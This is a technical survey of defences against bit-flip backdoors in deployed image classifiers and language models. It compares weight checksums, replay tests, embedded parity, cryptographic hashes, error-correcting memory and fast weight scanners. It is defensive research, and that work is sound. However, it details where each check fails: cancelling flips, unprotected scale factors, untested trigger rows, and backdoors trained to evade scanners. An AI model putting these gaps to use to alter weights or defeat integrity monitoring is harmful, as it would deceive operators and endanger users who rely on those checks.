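Checking running weights against a trusted record of the scanned weights is easier than scanning for a backdoor. The check only has to detect whether the weights have changed, so the defender doesn't need to search for a trigger or collect backdoored models to set a threshold.

A cryptographic hash of the whole model detects any change, but computing it requires reading every weight. Methods that need less computation can run with every answer, but each misses some changes.

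### A checksum for four weights

The simplest record is a sum of the weights. Suppose four 8-bit weights are 12, −7, 30 and 5. They add up to 40, and the defender stores that number. If the top bit of the first weight flips, 12 becomes −116 and the sum becomes −88. The two sums differ, so at least one weight has changed, although the defender can't tell which from the sums.

A plain sum fails when two changes cancel. If the top bit of −7 flips as well, that weight becomes 121, and −116 + 121 + 30 + 5 is 40 again. An attacker who knew the defender was only adding up weights could look for such pairs.

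### RADAR: a check on every load

*RADAR*, by Li and colleagues, builds a fast check from sums like these and makes it harder for an attacker to find pairs of changes that cancel out. The check runs whenever the processor fetches weights from main memory, before it uses them.

1. Divide the weights of each layer into groups of equal size.
2. Choose the members of each group from places that are far apart. With 128 weights in groups of 16, the first group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. This is called interleaving.
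3. Use a secret 16-bit key to decide whether to add or subtract each weight.
4. Work out the resulting sum M for each group and keep only two bits of it, which form the group's signature. The first bit records whether M/256, rounded down, is odd. The second does the same for M/128. Store the signatures in protected memory on the chip.
5. Each time the weights arrive from main memory, calculate the signatures again and compare them with the stored ones.
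6. If a signature differs, set every weight in that group to zero and carry on.

If the four weights above form one group and the key adds all of them, the original sum of 40 gives 0 for both divisions, so both signature bits are 0. The altered sum of −88 gives −1 for both, which is odd, so both bits become 1.

Flipping the top bit of one weight moves M by 128, so the second bit of the signature always changes. Two such flips in the same direction move M by 256 and change the first bit. Two in opposite directions cancel, as in the example, unless the key treats the two weights differently. If the key subtracts −7 instead of adding it, both flips together move the sum from 54 to −202, which changes the first bit. With another key, two flips in the same direction might cancel. But an attacker without the key cannot tell which pairs cancel, and interleaving also hides which weights share a group.

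Li and colleagues tested the method against attacks that flip ten bits to ruin a network's accuracy. On average, it detected 9.6 of the ten flips in a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet. One detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, so the method would miss a whole attack much less often than it misses a single flip. They also simulated ten random top-bit flips in a 512-weight layer divided into groups of 32, and the method missed about one attack in 100,000.

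The signatures for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 kilobytes with groups of 512 weights. On a simulated Arm processor, the interleaved version added 1.83% to the processing time for each image. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, needed 36.4 kilobytes and added about 10%.

Setting a group to zero works as a quick repair because most weights are close to zero. The table shows accuracy before the attack, after ten flips and after this repair.

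| Network | Before | After ten flips | Repaired, smaller groups | Repaired, larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% (groups of 8) | 61.32% (groups of 32) |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% (groups of 128) | 60.69% (groups of 512) |

The paper's abstract says ResNet-18 recovers to above 69%, but none of the detailed results reach that figure. The 5.6-kilobyte version, with groups of 512, recovers to about 61%.

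These results are only indirect evidence about backdoors. Li and colleagues designed the signature around attacks that destroy accuracy, which nearly always flip the top bit. In their sample of 1,000 flips for each network, all the flips on ResNet-20 and 913 of those on ResNet-18 were in the top bit. A backdoor attack may change other bits. A flip in the second-highest bit moves the sum by 64, which changes the two-bit signature only about half the time. Adding a third signature bit fixes this for the second-highest bit but not for lower bits. The method also assumes 8-bit weights, but the best-documented one-bit backdoor attack changed 32-bit weights.

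Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested RADAR on language models against an attacker who knew every detail of the defence. In each of three models, they had found a single bit flip that ruined the output. With RADAR in place, two coordinated flips could do the same damage without changing the signature.

In tests on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor, checking the weights added at most 4.9% to the time needed to read a long prompt, but up to 130.8% to the time needed to generate each token of the answer. To generate a token, the processor has to read nearly all the weights but does relatively little arithmetic, so reading them again for the check can double the work. The tests used a software version written for the comparison, and a check built into the hardware could be much faster.

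### LM-Fix: replaying a known input

A defender can also check the weights by running the model on a fixed test input. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) does this while a language model is known to be clean, and stores the final row of numbers the model produces before it picks a token. Later it runs the same input again and compares the two rows. If any number differs, something in the calculation has changed.

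In the strictest setting, the server generates an answer, runs the test, and sends the answer to the user only if the test passes. The test produces just one token, so it takes much less time than generating a normal answer.

LM-Fix can detect an altered weight even if the answers to ordinary inputs stay the same, because it compares every output number exactly, so a tiny shift is enough. A test that compared only the chosen token would probably miss most such changes.

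Tahmasivand and colleagues made 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten language models, ranging from 1 billion to about 30 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the ten models. The extra time is for a test after every answer, with answers of up to 200 tokens.

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8.1% to 47.6% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
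| 10 tokens | 65.8% to 96.7% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The abstract gives a detection rate above 94%, which matches the average for the 200-token test. Five of the ten models fell below that average. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. Detection rose to nearly 100% when several bits flipped at once.

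In a smaller test on one model, LM-Fix caught every attempt at two published attacks that remove a model's safety training by flipping 5 to 25 bits. Neither attack creates a backdoor with a trigger.

Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, object that a single fixed input may not use every part of the model, which an attacker who adapts to that input could exploit. Backdoors make the objection more serious. A 200-token test reads at most 200 rows of the table of token weights, which can have more than 100,000 rows. If an attacker changed only the row for a trigger word, the test could pass, unless the model also uses that table to score its outputs. A checksum or hash of the table would detect the change.

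Exact comparison also requires the clean calculation to give the same numbers every time. The operator has to keep the processor type, the software and the number of inputs processed together the same for the test, because changing any of these can alter the rounding and cause a false alarm. Besides changes to stored weights, the test can detect faults in the processor's cache or arithmetic, which a checksum of main memory would miss.

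### SANAI: parity hidden in the weights

A parity bit is an extra bit chosen so that a group of bits contains an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd. Error-correcting codes use many overlapping parity bits to locate an error as well as detect it. The usual disadvantage is the memory needed to store the extra bits.

SANAI, the 2026 method by Rahaman and colleagues, puts the parity bits inside the model. The software version works as follows.

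1. Flip random bits in one layer at a time and measure how far accuracy falls. Select the most sensitive layers for protection.
2. In those layers, take the highest few bits of each weight and calculate parity bits for them.
3. Write the parity bits into the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, scrambled with a secret key.
4. Use the key to decide which weights share a group, so that neighbouring weights end up in different groups.
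5. When the model loads its weights, read the parity bits back with the key and correct any errors.

In the version for language models, each group contains the top four bits from each of twelve weights, and the code can correct up to twelve wrong bits. An attack that flips only sign bits can change at most one bit per weight, or twelve per group, so the code can always repair the protected layers.

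The scattering in step 4 greatly improves error correction. In one test, an attack flipped 500 bits in a ResNet-18 classifier and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%. When neighbouring weights shared a group, 22 groups had more errors than the code could correct, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. With scattered groups, no group had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

Rahaman and colleagues also tried an attack that makes a classifier label one chosen class as another. SANAI reduced the attack's success rate from 93–98% to 0–8%. It worked well here because 97% of the flips were in the final layer, which it protected. The attack uses no trigger, and the paper doesn't test attacks that use one.

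SANAI's main limit is that it can protect only part of a model. It stores parity bits in the spare low bits of the unprotected layers, which have room to cover at most about 48% of the model, and most of the tests protected between 10% and 40%. With 10% of an ImageNet ResNet-18 protected, SANAI corrected every protected group after a 500-flip attack, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because of damage to the unprotected weights. An attacker who needs to flip only one bit to insert a backdoor might find a suitable one outside the protected layers.

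The headline result for random errors is that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal when 12% of bits are wrong, but a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost two points and a vision transformer on ImageNet lost nearly eight. The language-model results only go up to an 8% error rate, and one model's exam score had already fallen from 77.9% to 51.9% at 6%. Most of these tests also assumed that the layers holding the parity bits had no errors. These error rates are far higher than any known backdoor attack needs, so the results are more relevant to failing hardware than to backdoors.

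Rahaman and colleagues designed a small hardware checker, which is probably the more useful part of their work for integrity checking. They simulated it but did not manufacture it. The checker reads every block of 16 weights on the way from memory to the processor and detects any single flipped bit, including the lowest. It added 0.41% to the area of the chip and no delay. It raises an alarm and leaves repair to software, because a version that corrected errors on the spot made wrong corrections in 44% to 47% of the blocks that had more errors than it could handle.

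Embedding the parity bits changes the weights slightly. A defender who uses SANAI should therefore embed the parity first, then scan the resulting file and make any other trusted record from it.

### Full cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash turns data of any length into a short string of bits. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A defender can hash the scanned weights, store the result somewhere safe and compare it with a hash of the running copy. Changing any bit of the weights changes the hash. Unlike RADAR, this method doesn't depend on a secret key, so an attacker who knows how it works still cannot make two changes cancel out.

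Larger models take longer to check. Seven billion 16-bit weights take up 14 gigabytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives typical memory speeds of 100 gigabytes a second for an ordinary processor and at least 1,000 for a graphics processor. At those speeds, reading the weights once takes at least 0.14 seconds on an ordinary processor and about 0.014 seconds on a graphics processor. Hashing them takes longer, especially on an ordinary processor, which usually works through the data in sequence.

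A graphics processor can divide the work of hashing the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing the training and use of private models, splits the data into equal chunks, hashes them all at the same time, then joins the results in order and hashes them again. The final hash changes if any chunk is changed or moved. *Sentry* (2025) arranges the chunk hashes in a tree, where each higher hash is computed from those below it. A defender who keeps the whole tree can trace a mismatch to the chunk that changed without comparing the full model.

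The hash is only as trustworthy as the program that computes it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Aegis* that integrity checks generally need a secure monitoring process that runs continuously, which uses resources and is impractical on many ordinary devices. A secure process matters most when the attacker controls the host computer. An ordinary checking program is still useful on a shared server where the attacker can only disturb memory.

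### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few check bits with each word of data and tests them whenever the processor reads the word. A common design repairs one wrong bit per word and detects two. ECC needs no record of the model and protects everything else in memory too.

Simple codes can miss larger groups of errors, such as clusters of flips within one word or bursts across neighbouring locations (*BARE-AI*, 2026). In *ECC.fail* (2025), Kamadan, Wang and colleagues produced such errors on servers with DDR4 error-correcting memory. They altered a cryptographic key in memory so that a server accepted messages that the original key had not signed.

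Graphics memory has a similar history. According to OSG, error correction stopped the GPUHammer and GPUBreach attacks on Nvidia cards, but GPUThor causes several bit flips at once and can overwhelm it. Error correction slows machine-learning tasks by about 10% and reduces usable memory by 6% to 6.5%, according to Tom's Hardware.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) also doesn't detect tampering through ordinary writes. If an attacker who controls the server overwrites a weight, the memory calculates correct check bits for the new value. A hash of the weights would still reveal the change. ECC is worth having because it makes bit-flip attacks harder, but it can't replace comparing the weights with a trusted record.

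| Method | What it compares | What it can miss | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | A two-bit signature for each group of weights, on every load | Changes that cancel, and many changes in lower bits | 1.83% more time on a simulated processor, up to 130.8% more per token on a graphics processor |
| LM-Fix, 200-token test | The model's output for a fixed input | 0.2% to 8.9% of random single flips | 1.0% to 7.7% more time |
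| SANAI hardware checker | Parity bits hidden in each block of weights | Some combinations of several flips | 0.41% more chip area |
| Full cryptographic hash | Every bit of the weights | Nothing, in practice | At least one full read of the model per check |
| Error-correcting memory | Check bits for each memory word | Some groups of flips, and all ordinary writes | About 10% slower on a graphics card |

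### How long can a change go unnoticed?

If checks run every *T* seconds and a lasting change occurs at a random time between two checks, the average delay before the next check is *T*/2. With checks 600 seconds apart, the average delay is 300 seconds, during which a server that gives 200 answers a second would send 60,000 answers from the altered model. If the change came just after a check, the server would send up to 120,000.

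The table compares three intervals for the 14-gigabyte model. The last column shows the share of time that reading the weights alone would take at 1,000 gigabytes a second.

| Time between checks | Average delay | Answers sent, on average | Share of time spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 300 seconds | 60,000 | 0.002% |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 6,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 100 | 1.4% |

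Hashing would add to the last column, but the table suggests that an operator with a graphics processor has little reason to wait ten minutes between checks. Most of the answers sent before an alarm would be correct, since a backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger. But the operator doesn't know which inputs contained it, so all the answers are suspect.

These delays assume that the next check detects the change. A full hash will, but a fixed LM-Fix test that misses a flip once will keep missing it, because the same altered weight gives the same result every time. Using several test inputs in turn would help, but each would need its own stored reference.

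Periodic checks can miss an attacker who changes the weights and restores them between checks. Tahmasivand and colleagues reply that bit-flip attacks are slow, citing about 30 hours of work per memory bank to produce one effective flip on a graphics card, and days to find weak cells in error-correcting memory. This is only partly convincing because most of that time goes into preparation, while the weights are still intact. A one-bit attack leaves no changed weight to detect until the bit flips, which may be the last step, and the model is then already dangerous. Slowness gives more protection against attacks that need many flips. In the *Aegis* experiments, each flip took tens or even hundreds of seconds, so a check every minute would probably catch a ten-bit attack before it was complete.

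Continuous checks answer the objection better. RADAR and the SANAI hardware checker test weights as they arrive from memory, so an altered weight must pass the check before it can affect an answer. If the attacker restores the weight before the processor reads it, the change does no harm. The remaining gap is between the check and the calculation, while the weights are in on-chip memory. Li and colleagues assume an attacker cannot alter that memory.

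LM-Fix comes close to this when it runs its test after the model generates each answer and before the user receives any of it. The test can catch a change that is still present when it runs, but it would miss one that someone makes and reverses while the model is still generating the answer.

Continuous checks use short signatures or partial tests, which an informed attacker may be able to satisfy. A full hash is slower but doesn't have this weakness. It therefore makes sense to run a quick check on every load or answer and a full hash every minute or so. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest a related approach for future work, in which a lightweight checksum triggers a deeper test when it finds an anomaly.

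### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the weights covered by the record had their recorded values when the check read them. It does not rule out a backdoor that was already in the scanned file.

A check can also miss changes if the record covers only a model's 8-bit numbers. If someone doubles a scale factor from 0.005 to 0.01, every weight that depends on it doubles, but the 8-bit numbers still match. Liu and Chen cite recent work on attacks that target scale factors and are not stopped by existing protection for the main weights. The record should therefore include scale factors, biases, the table of token weights and the values used for normalisation, which keeps a layer's internal values within a suitable range.

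Even when the running weights match the trusted record, the chip or the compiler can still cause wrong answers. Replaying test inputs can reveal these faults, but only the ones those inputs trigger.

### What to do after an alarm

The operator should first stop sending answers from the affected copy, or switch to another machine, and save the altered weights. The operator can then restore the model by reloading a trusted file and checking its hash. Afterward, the operator needs to review the answers sent since the last successful check and find out how the change happened.

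Automatic repair can hinder an investigation by erasing the evidence of what the attacker changed. RADAR's repair sets a whole group of weights to zero, while SANAI and LM-Fix restore the original values. A system that repairs itself should first record the position and altered value of every affected weight.

LM-Fix tries to avoid a full reload. It first clears the cache and repeats the test, in case the fault was only in the cache. If the test still fails, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer, locates the affected rows and columns of weights, and solves equations to recover the lost values. For example, if the test values are 2 and 3 and the original weights were 12 and −7, the stored output is 2 × 12 + 3 × (−7) = 3. If only the first weight is damaged, solving 2w − 21 = 3 gives back 12.

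Real layers need many such equations, and LM-Fix treats the bits of each weight as a whole number to avoid rounding errors. It can restore up to 50 damaged weights per layer. Tahmasivand and colleagues found that this was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model, and that the stored data increased memory use by 1.9% to 5%.

Karamat and colleagues designed BitFlipScope to locate damage in a large language model after it has occurred. They point out that reloading the model can be slow because of storage and network limits, and that the saved copy may itself be damaged. If a clean copy is available, the tool runs the same inputs through both models and compares the internal values after each block of layers. The first clear difference marks the damaged block. The tool then narrows the search to one part of that block, hashes its weight tables, and compares individual weights only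 in tables whose hashes differ.

For a typical 16-block model, this reduced the number of comparisons from about 1.88 billion to 16.8 million. Replacing the damaged table with its clean version fully restored accuracy in every case. A defender who keeps a separate hash for each table could skip the first stages and go straight to the table that changed.

Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope can identify only the damaged block. It slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and looks for one that affects the model's errors far more than the others. Switching off that block partly restores the model.

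| Model | Exam accuracy before | After one bit flip | With the damaged block switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

These flips almost destroyed the models, which made the damaged block easy to identify. A well-made backdoor hardly changes the errors on ordinary inputs, so this version of the tool would probably not find it. A loss of 10 to 13 points is also a lot to accept when a trusted file can be reloaded instead, even if reloading takes several minutes.

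### Designs that limit what a change can do

Some defences alter the model so that a few flipped bits have less effect, rather than checking for changes. This can help on devices that cannot run a secure checker, or in the time before a checker raises an alarm.

Aegis is one of the few defenses tested directly against backdoors. It adds small classifiers, called exits, to the inner layers of an image classifier. For each photograph, the program picks a few exits at random, usually three, and takes the answer from the first one that is confident enough, so the photograph often never reaches the layer the attacker changed. Wang and colleagues also train the exits on a copy of the model with flipped bits to make them more robust to damage in earlier layers.

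The researchers allowed each attack 50 bit flips and tested two network designs on four image sets. TBT, the 2019 attack by Rakin and colleagues, changes only the final layer. ProFlip, a later attack, can change any layer. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates.

| Backdoor attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 64.1% to 100% | 10.1% to 36.0% | 27.0% to 58.1% |
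| ProFlip | 77.4% to 99.1% | 15.6% to 33.9% | 25.8% to 43.6% |

Aegis reduced clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. It also cut the average time per image roughly in half on two small devices, because many images left the network early. In a test with real memory errors, the TBT attack with ten flipped bits succeeded 77.8% of the time on the ordinary model and 2.0% of the time on the protected one.

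The last column matters most, since attackers may well learn how a deployed product works. A success rate of 40% is still dangerous for a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly. If each photograph independently had a 40% chance of being misread, the chance of misreading at least one of three would be 78%, although a majority vote would fail less often. The experiments predate the one-bit attacks of 2025, and nobody appears to have tested Aegis against them.

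The same study shows that a defence against bit flips that ruin accuracy may not stop backdoors. An earlier defence restricts every weight to −1 or +1, which makes a network's accuracy much harder to ruin, but on one CIFAR-10 network it raised the TBT backdoor's success rate from 71.1% to 90.4%.

Rotated Robustness applies damage limitation to language models. Liu and Chen found that the most damaging bit flips affect weights that multiply unusually large internal values. In one small model, one internal value reached about 6 while most stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight that multiplies 6 has at least 30 times the effect of the same error in a weight that multiplies a value in that range.

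Their method spreads the large value over many positions and adjusts the weights to compensate. In matrix form, a layer's output is

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where X holds the internal values, W the weights, and Q is a rotation, so that QQᵀ leaves everything unchanged. With two positions, Q can turn the values (6, 0) into about (4.24, 4.24). If the weights were (0.5, 0.2), they become about (0.495, 0.212), and the output is still 3. An error of 1 in the first weight would have changed the output by 6 before the rotation, but now changes it by 4.24. Each further round of mixing divides the large value by √2 again, so ten rounds reduce 6 to about 0.19.

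To reproduce the single-bit failures mentioned earlier, an attacker who knew about the defence had to flip 1,906 bits in the smallest of the three models and 12,197 in the one that needed the most. Liu and Chen caution that other attacks on the protected models might need fewer. With the rotation, reading a prompt took 5.2% to 14.1% longer and generating each token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer.

The experiments tested whether the models still worked, not whether someone could insert a backdoor. An attacker can choose a trigger to suit the rotated model, and the experiments don't show how well the defence would work against such a trigger. The defence also leaves out token tables, normalisation values and scale factors, so a defender would still need a hash or another integrity check for those parts.

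## Can a running model be rescanned without a trusted record?

A defender who has no trusted record can still scan the running weights for signs of a backdoor, but the scan must be fast enough to repeat while the model answers requests. The main example is DFBScanner, which Yu and colleagues described in May 2026. It examines only the final layer of an image classifier and takes about a millisecond. It detected all 40 backdoors in a test on bit-flipped models, but it needs known clean models for comparison, and an attacker who knows how it works can often evade it.

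### When the record is missing

An operator who takes over a service may have no copy of the model's weights from before deployment. A supplier may install a model on a device without publishing the model's hash. If a model keeps learning after deployment, any record of its weights goes out of date with each update.

The defender may have no test data either. In *FreeEagle*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of maintainers of model-sharing platforms who have no clean samples for the models they host.

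If the weights are supposed to stay fixed, the defender can scan the running copy thoroughly once, hash it, and use that hash as the record from then on. Repeated scanning is therefore most useful for models whose weights keep changing.

### How fast a live scan has to be

In the bit-flip test described below, MM-BD took about 30 seconds to scan each model and BARBIE took about 126 seconds. A server that gives 200 answers a second would give roughly 6,000 answers during the MM-BD scan and 25,000 during the BARBIE scan. On classifiers with 200 classes, BARBIE took more than five hours on average, during which the same server would give about 3.8 million answers. Both scanners also ran on graphics processors, which a live service may need for its own work.

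DFBScanner avoids the class-by-class search that makes these scans slow, and it doesn't run any inputs through the model. The final layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 classifier has 5,120 weights (512 per class) and ten biases, which together are less than 0.05% of the model's roughly 11 million weights.

The average scan took 1.06 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and 4.84 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. These times don't include loading the weights, so a scan of live memory would take somewhat longer. A five-millisecond scan every second would use only 0.5% of one processor's time.

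Reading a whole 8-bit ResNet-18 takes about 0.1 milliseconds at the memory speed of 100 gigabytes a second used in the previous section, so speed alone is not a reason to choose this scan over a hash.

### Why a backdoor tends to mark the final layer

The final layer gives class *i* the score

w_i · f(x) + b_i

where f(x) is the row of features that the earlier layers compute from the photograph, w_i is the class's row of weights and b_i is its bias. Let δ be the shift that the trigger causes in the features. The target class *t* beats another class *j* by a margin Δ if

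(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > Δ

This must hold for every other class *j*. When the photograph shows class *j*, the first term is normally negative because the ordinary features favour the correct answer, so the trigger and the biases have to outweigh it.

Suppose there are only two features. A stop sign has features (3, 0), and the trigger adds (0, 2). The weights are (2, 0.5) for "stop" and (0, 0.5) for "speed limit", and both biases are zero. With the trigger, "stop" scores 7 and "speed limit" scores 1.

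If the attacker raises the second "speed limit" weight from 0.5 to 4.5, "speed limit" scores 9 and wins when the trigger is present. A plain stop sign still scores 6 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit". The change makes the length of the "speed limit" row (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) 4.5, compared with 2.06 for the "stop" row. If the attacker instead raised only the bias enough for "speed limit" to win with the trigger, plain stop signs would be misclassified too.

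The inequality does not prove that the final layer must change. If changes in earlier layers give the trigger the same features as a real speed-limit sign, the existing final-layer weights will produce the wrong answer. The scanner therefore relies on a tendency that Yu and colleagues observed in many attacks.

### From 62 indicators to a verdict

The mark that a backdoor leaves varies with the network and the trigger. DFBScanner can draw on twelve basic measurements of each class.

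| What they describe | Measurements for each class |
|---|---|
| Typical weight and spread | Mean weight, absolute value of that mean, variance, standard deviation |
| Strength | Average absolute weight, length of the row, share of squared weight |
| Built-in preference | Bias, bias plus the sum of the weights, scaled mean plus scaled bias |
| Shape of the decision | Difference in direction from other rows, a certainty score based on the sum of the weights |

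Each measurement also gives four indicators of how far the class lies from the others, such as the number of standard deviations from the average, which brings the count to 60. Two more combine the mean weight with the bias, for a total of 62.

Several measurements are necessary because an attack can leave one of them unchanged. For example, a row of 512 weights, half of them 0.05 and half −0.05, has a mean of 0 and a length of 1.13. With the scale factor of 0.005 from the earlier 8-bit example, flipping the sign bit turns 0.05 into −0.59 and −0.05 into 0.59. If an attacker flips the sign bits of five weights of each kind, the mean stays at 0 but the length rises to 2.18.

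The scan then has four steps.

1. Calculate the chosen indicators for every class, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Average them to give each class one anomaly score.
3. Compare the list of scores with the average list from known clean models, using cosine similarity. This equals 1 when two lists have the same proportions, and falls as their proportions diverge.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, flag the model and name the class with the highest score as the likely target.

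For example, suppose clean four-class models have average scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. A model with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 has a similarity of 0.99 to those averages. One with scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 has a similarity of 0.93. A threshold of 0.95 would flag only the second model, with the third class as the suspected target.

Comparing the whole list accounts for classes that score high even in clean models, perhaps because they had more training images. But the defender needs clean models with the same design and task to know what is normal. Choosing indicators separately for each network and image set also makes the check faster. Using all 62 indicators took an average of 728 milliseconds per model, while the tailored version took about one millisecond.

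### The test on models altered by bit flips

Yu and colleagues applied two published attacks, TBT (Rakin and colleagues, 2019) and the later HPT, to 8-bit classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They scanned 20 altered models and 10 clean ones for each of two network designs.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on HTell, a companion scanner. HTell feeds random numbers directly into the last part of the network and checks whether one class receives an unusually large share of the probability. The table combines results from the two papers.

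| Scanner | Altered ResNet-18 models flagged | Altered VGG-16 models flagged | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 30.32 seconds |
| DQ | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.12 milliseconds |
| BARBIE | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 125.7 seconds |
| HTell | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2.53 milliseconds |
| DFBScanner | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.22 milliseconds |

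DQ is as fast as DFBScanner but missed 16 of the 40 altered models. It uses only the average weight, which Yu and colleagues found insufficient to detect these attacks. The length of each class's row was enough to separate altered models from clean ones and identify the target class.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than the detections, because the test included only 20 clean models.

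DFBScanner also did well against DFBA, an attack that edits a model's weights directly. It flagged all 64 altered models and none of the 64 clean ones. The scan took about 0.25 milliseconds or less, compared with about 11 milliseconds for the attack. Yu and colleagues conclude that such a fast scan effectively prevents the attack, but the scan can only detect the change after it has been made.

### Results on the full benchmark

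On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.22% of the backdoors and flagged 4.19% of the clean models. The paper's abstract reports 97.17% and 0.95% for a smaller set, but 4.19% is the safer estimate of the false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues drew the smaller set from the larger one, which implies 2 false alarms among its 210 clean models and 14 among the remaining 172.

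The difference between the two false-positive rates matters if backdoors are rare. If one running model in 100 has a backdoor, about one flag in five would be correct at the higher rate, and about half at the lower rate.

Rescanning the same clean weights does not add new false alarms, because the calculation gives the same result each time. But a clean model that the scanner wrongly flags will fail every scan until its weights or the threshold change. Reese and colleagues suggest combining weight analysis with trigger inversion. An operator could run the faster weight analysis continuously, save a copy of any model it flags, and run the slower trigger inversion on that copy to look for an actual trigger.

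DFBScanner did worse on CIFAR-10, the image set in the bit-flip test, detecting 90.16% of backdoors with a 7.14% false-alarm rate. Detection was 100% for ResNet-18, 80% for VGG-16 and 66% for CNN6, a small network. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the several fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16 and CNN6, which can spread the signs of a backdoor beyond the final layer. With eight different patch triggers, DFBScanner found 8 of 32 backdoors in CNN6 networks, while MM-BD found 14.

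VGG-16 probably got a perfect score in the bit-flip test because the attacks concentrate their changes in the final layer. A backdoor inserted by changing earlier layers could be harder to find.

### Would it work on a live server?

The bit-flip test covers two older attacks on small image classifiers. Neither paper tests the one-bit attacks of 2025 or the attack by Roy and colleagues, which accounts for real memory chips. The scanner also examined finished models, so the test did not measure how reliably the scanner could read weights from a busy service.

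Setting the scanners' thresholds is another obstacle. To configure the scanners for the bit-flip test of HTell and its rivals, the researchers trained another 10 clean and 5 backdoored 8-bit models. An operator without the original training images may be unable to do the same. Reese and colleagues also warn that compressing a model, for example by storing its weights in fewer bits, can change the weights in ways that resemble or hide a backdoor.

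The scanner doesn't need examples of every attack. When Yu and colleagues configured it with a random half of the attack types, it still detected 88.17% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10, with 3.17% false alarms.

They also tried setting the threshold without any known clean models. They mixed a few backdoored models into a large group of clean ones and looked for models whose scores differed from the rest. With three backdoored models for each combination of network and image set, the scan found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones.

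This could help a company that runs many separately trained models of the same design, but not an operator with only one. If a company runs many copies of a single model, comparing their weights directly is simpler and more sensitive, unless an attacker has altered them all in the same way.

### Attackers who know about the scanner

Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner against two kinds of backdoor designed to avoid it. On CIFAR-10, detection fell to 65.0% for one kind and 11.7% for the other. On traffic signs, it fell to 56.7% and 2.5%. They report that the more evasive kind lost two to three percentage points of clean accuracy and eight to nine points of attack success.

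A defender should not rely on evasion reducing the model's clean accuracy or the attack's success. In a similar test of HTell, detection fell to 10.7% and 5.0%, while clean accuracy dropped by less than one point and attack success rose slightly. Moving HTell's test to an earlier part of the network raised detection to about 90%, though nobody appears to have tested that version against an attacker who expects it.

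All these evasive backdoors were created through training. An attacker who can flip only a few bits in memory has fewer ways to hide a backdoor, so detection rates might fall less, but neither paper measures this.

### Has anyone repeated the results?

As of December 2026, DFBScanner appears to have no independent replication. The HTell results add little independent evidence because they come from largely the same group, and the scanners shared by the two bit-flip tests have identical detection counts in both.

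DFBScanner's detection rate could drop on unfamiliar models, as DQ's did. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) reported 98% detection for DQ, with under 4% false alarms, on a varied set of image classifiers. That result applies to patch triggers. For photo filters, the paper reported that DQ missed 16.3% of backdoors at a false-alarm rate of 9.0%. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of seven scanners, DQ detected only 64% of the backdoors.

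Evidence from the TrojAI programme only partly supports the general approach. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. They report results as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One detector based on summaries of the weights scored 0.98 on a set of reinforcement-learning agents but only 0.68 on a set of image classifiers.

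A scan's success also depends on what it measures. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), the average size of the weight tables distinguished clean from poisoned ResNet models no better than chance because the two groups' values overlapped so much. DFBScanner's row-length measurement may work better because it compares classes within one layer instead of averaging over a whole network.

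### Are there equivalents for language models?

A backdoor may make a language model output a long passage of text, so no single token's row in the final layer has to stand out. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) examined nine backdoored models that only had to choose between two classes. Even in these models, they did not find the final-layer marks seen in image classifiers.

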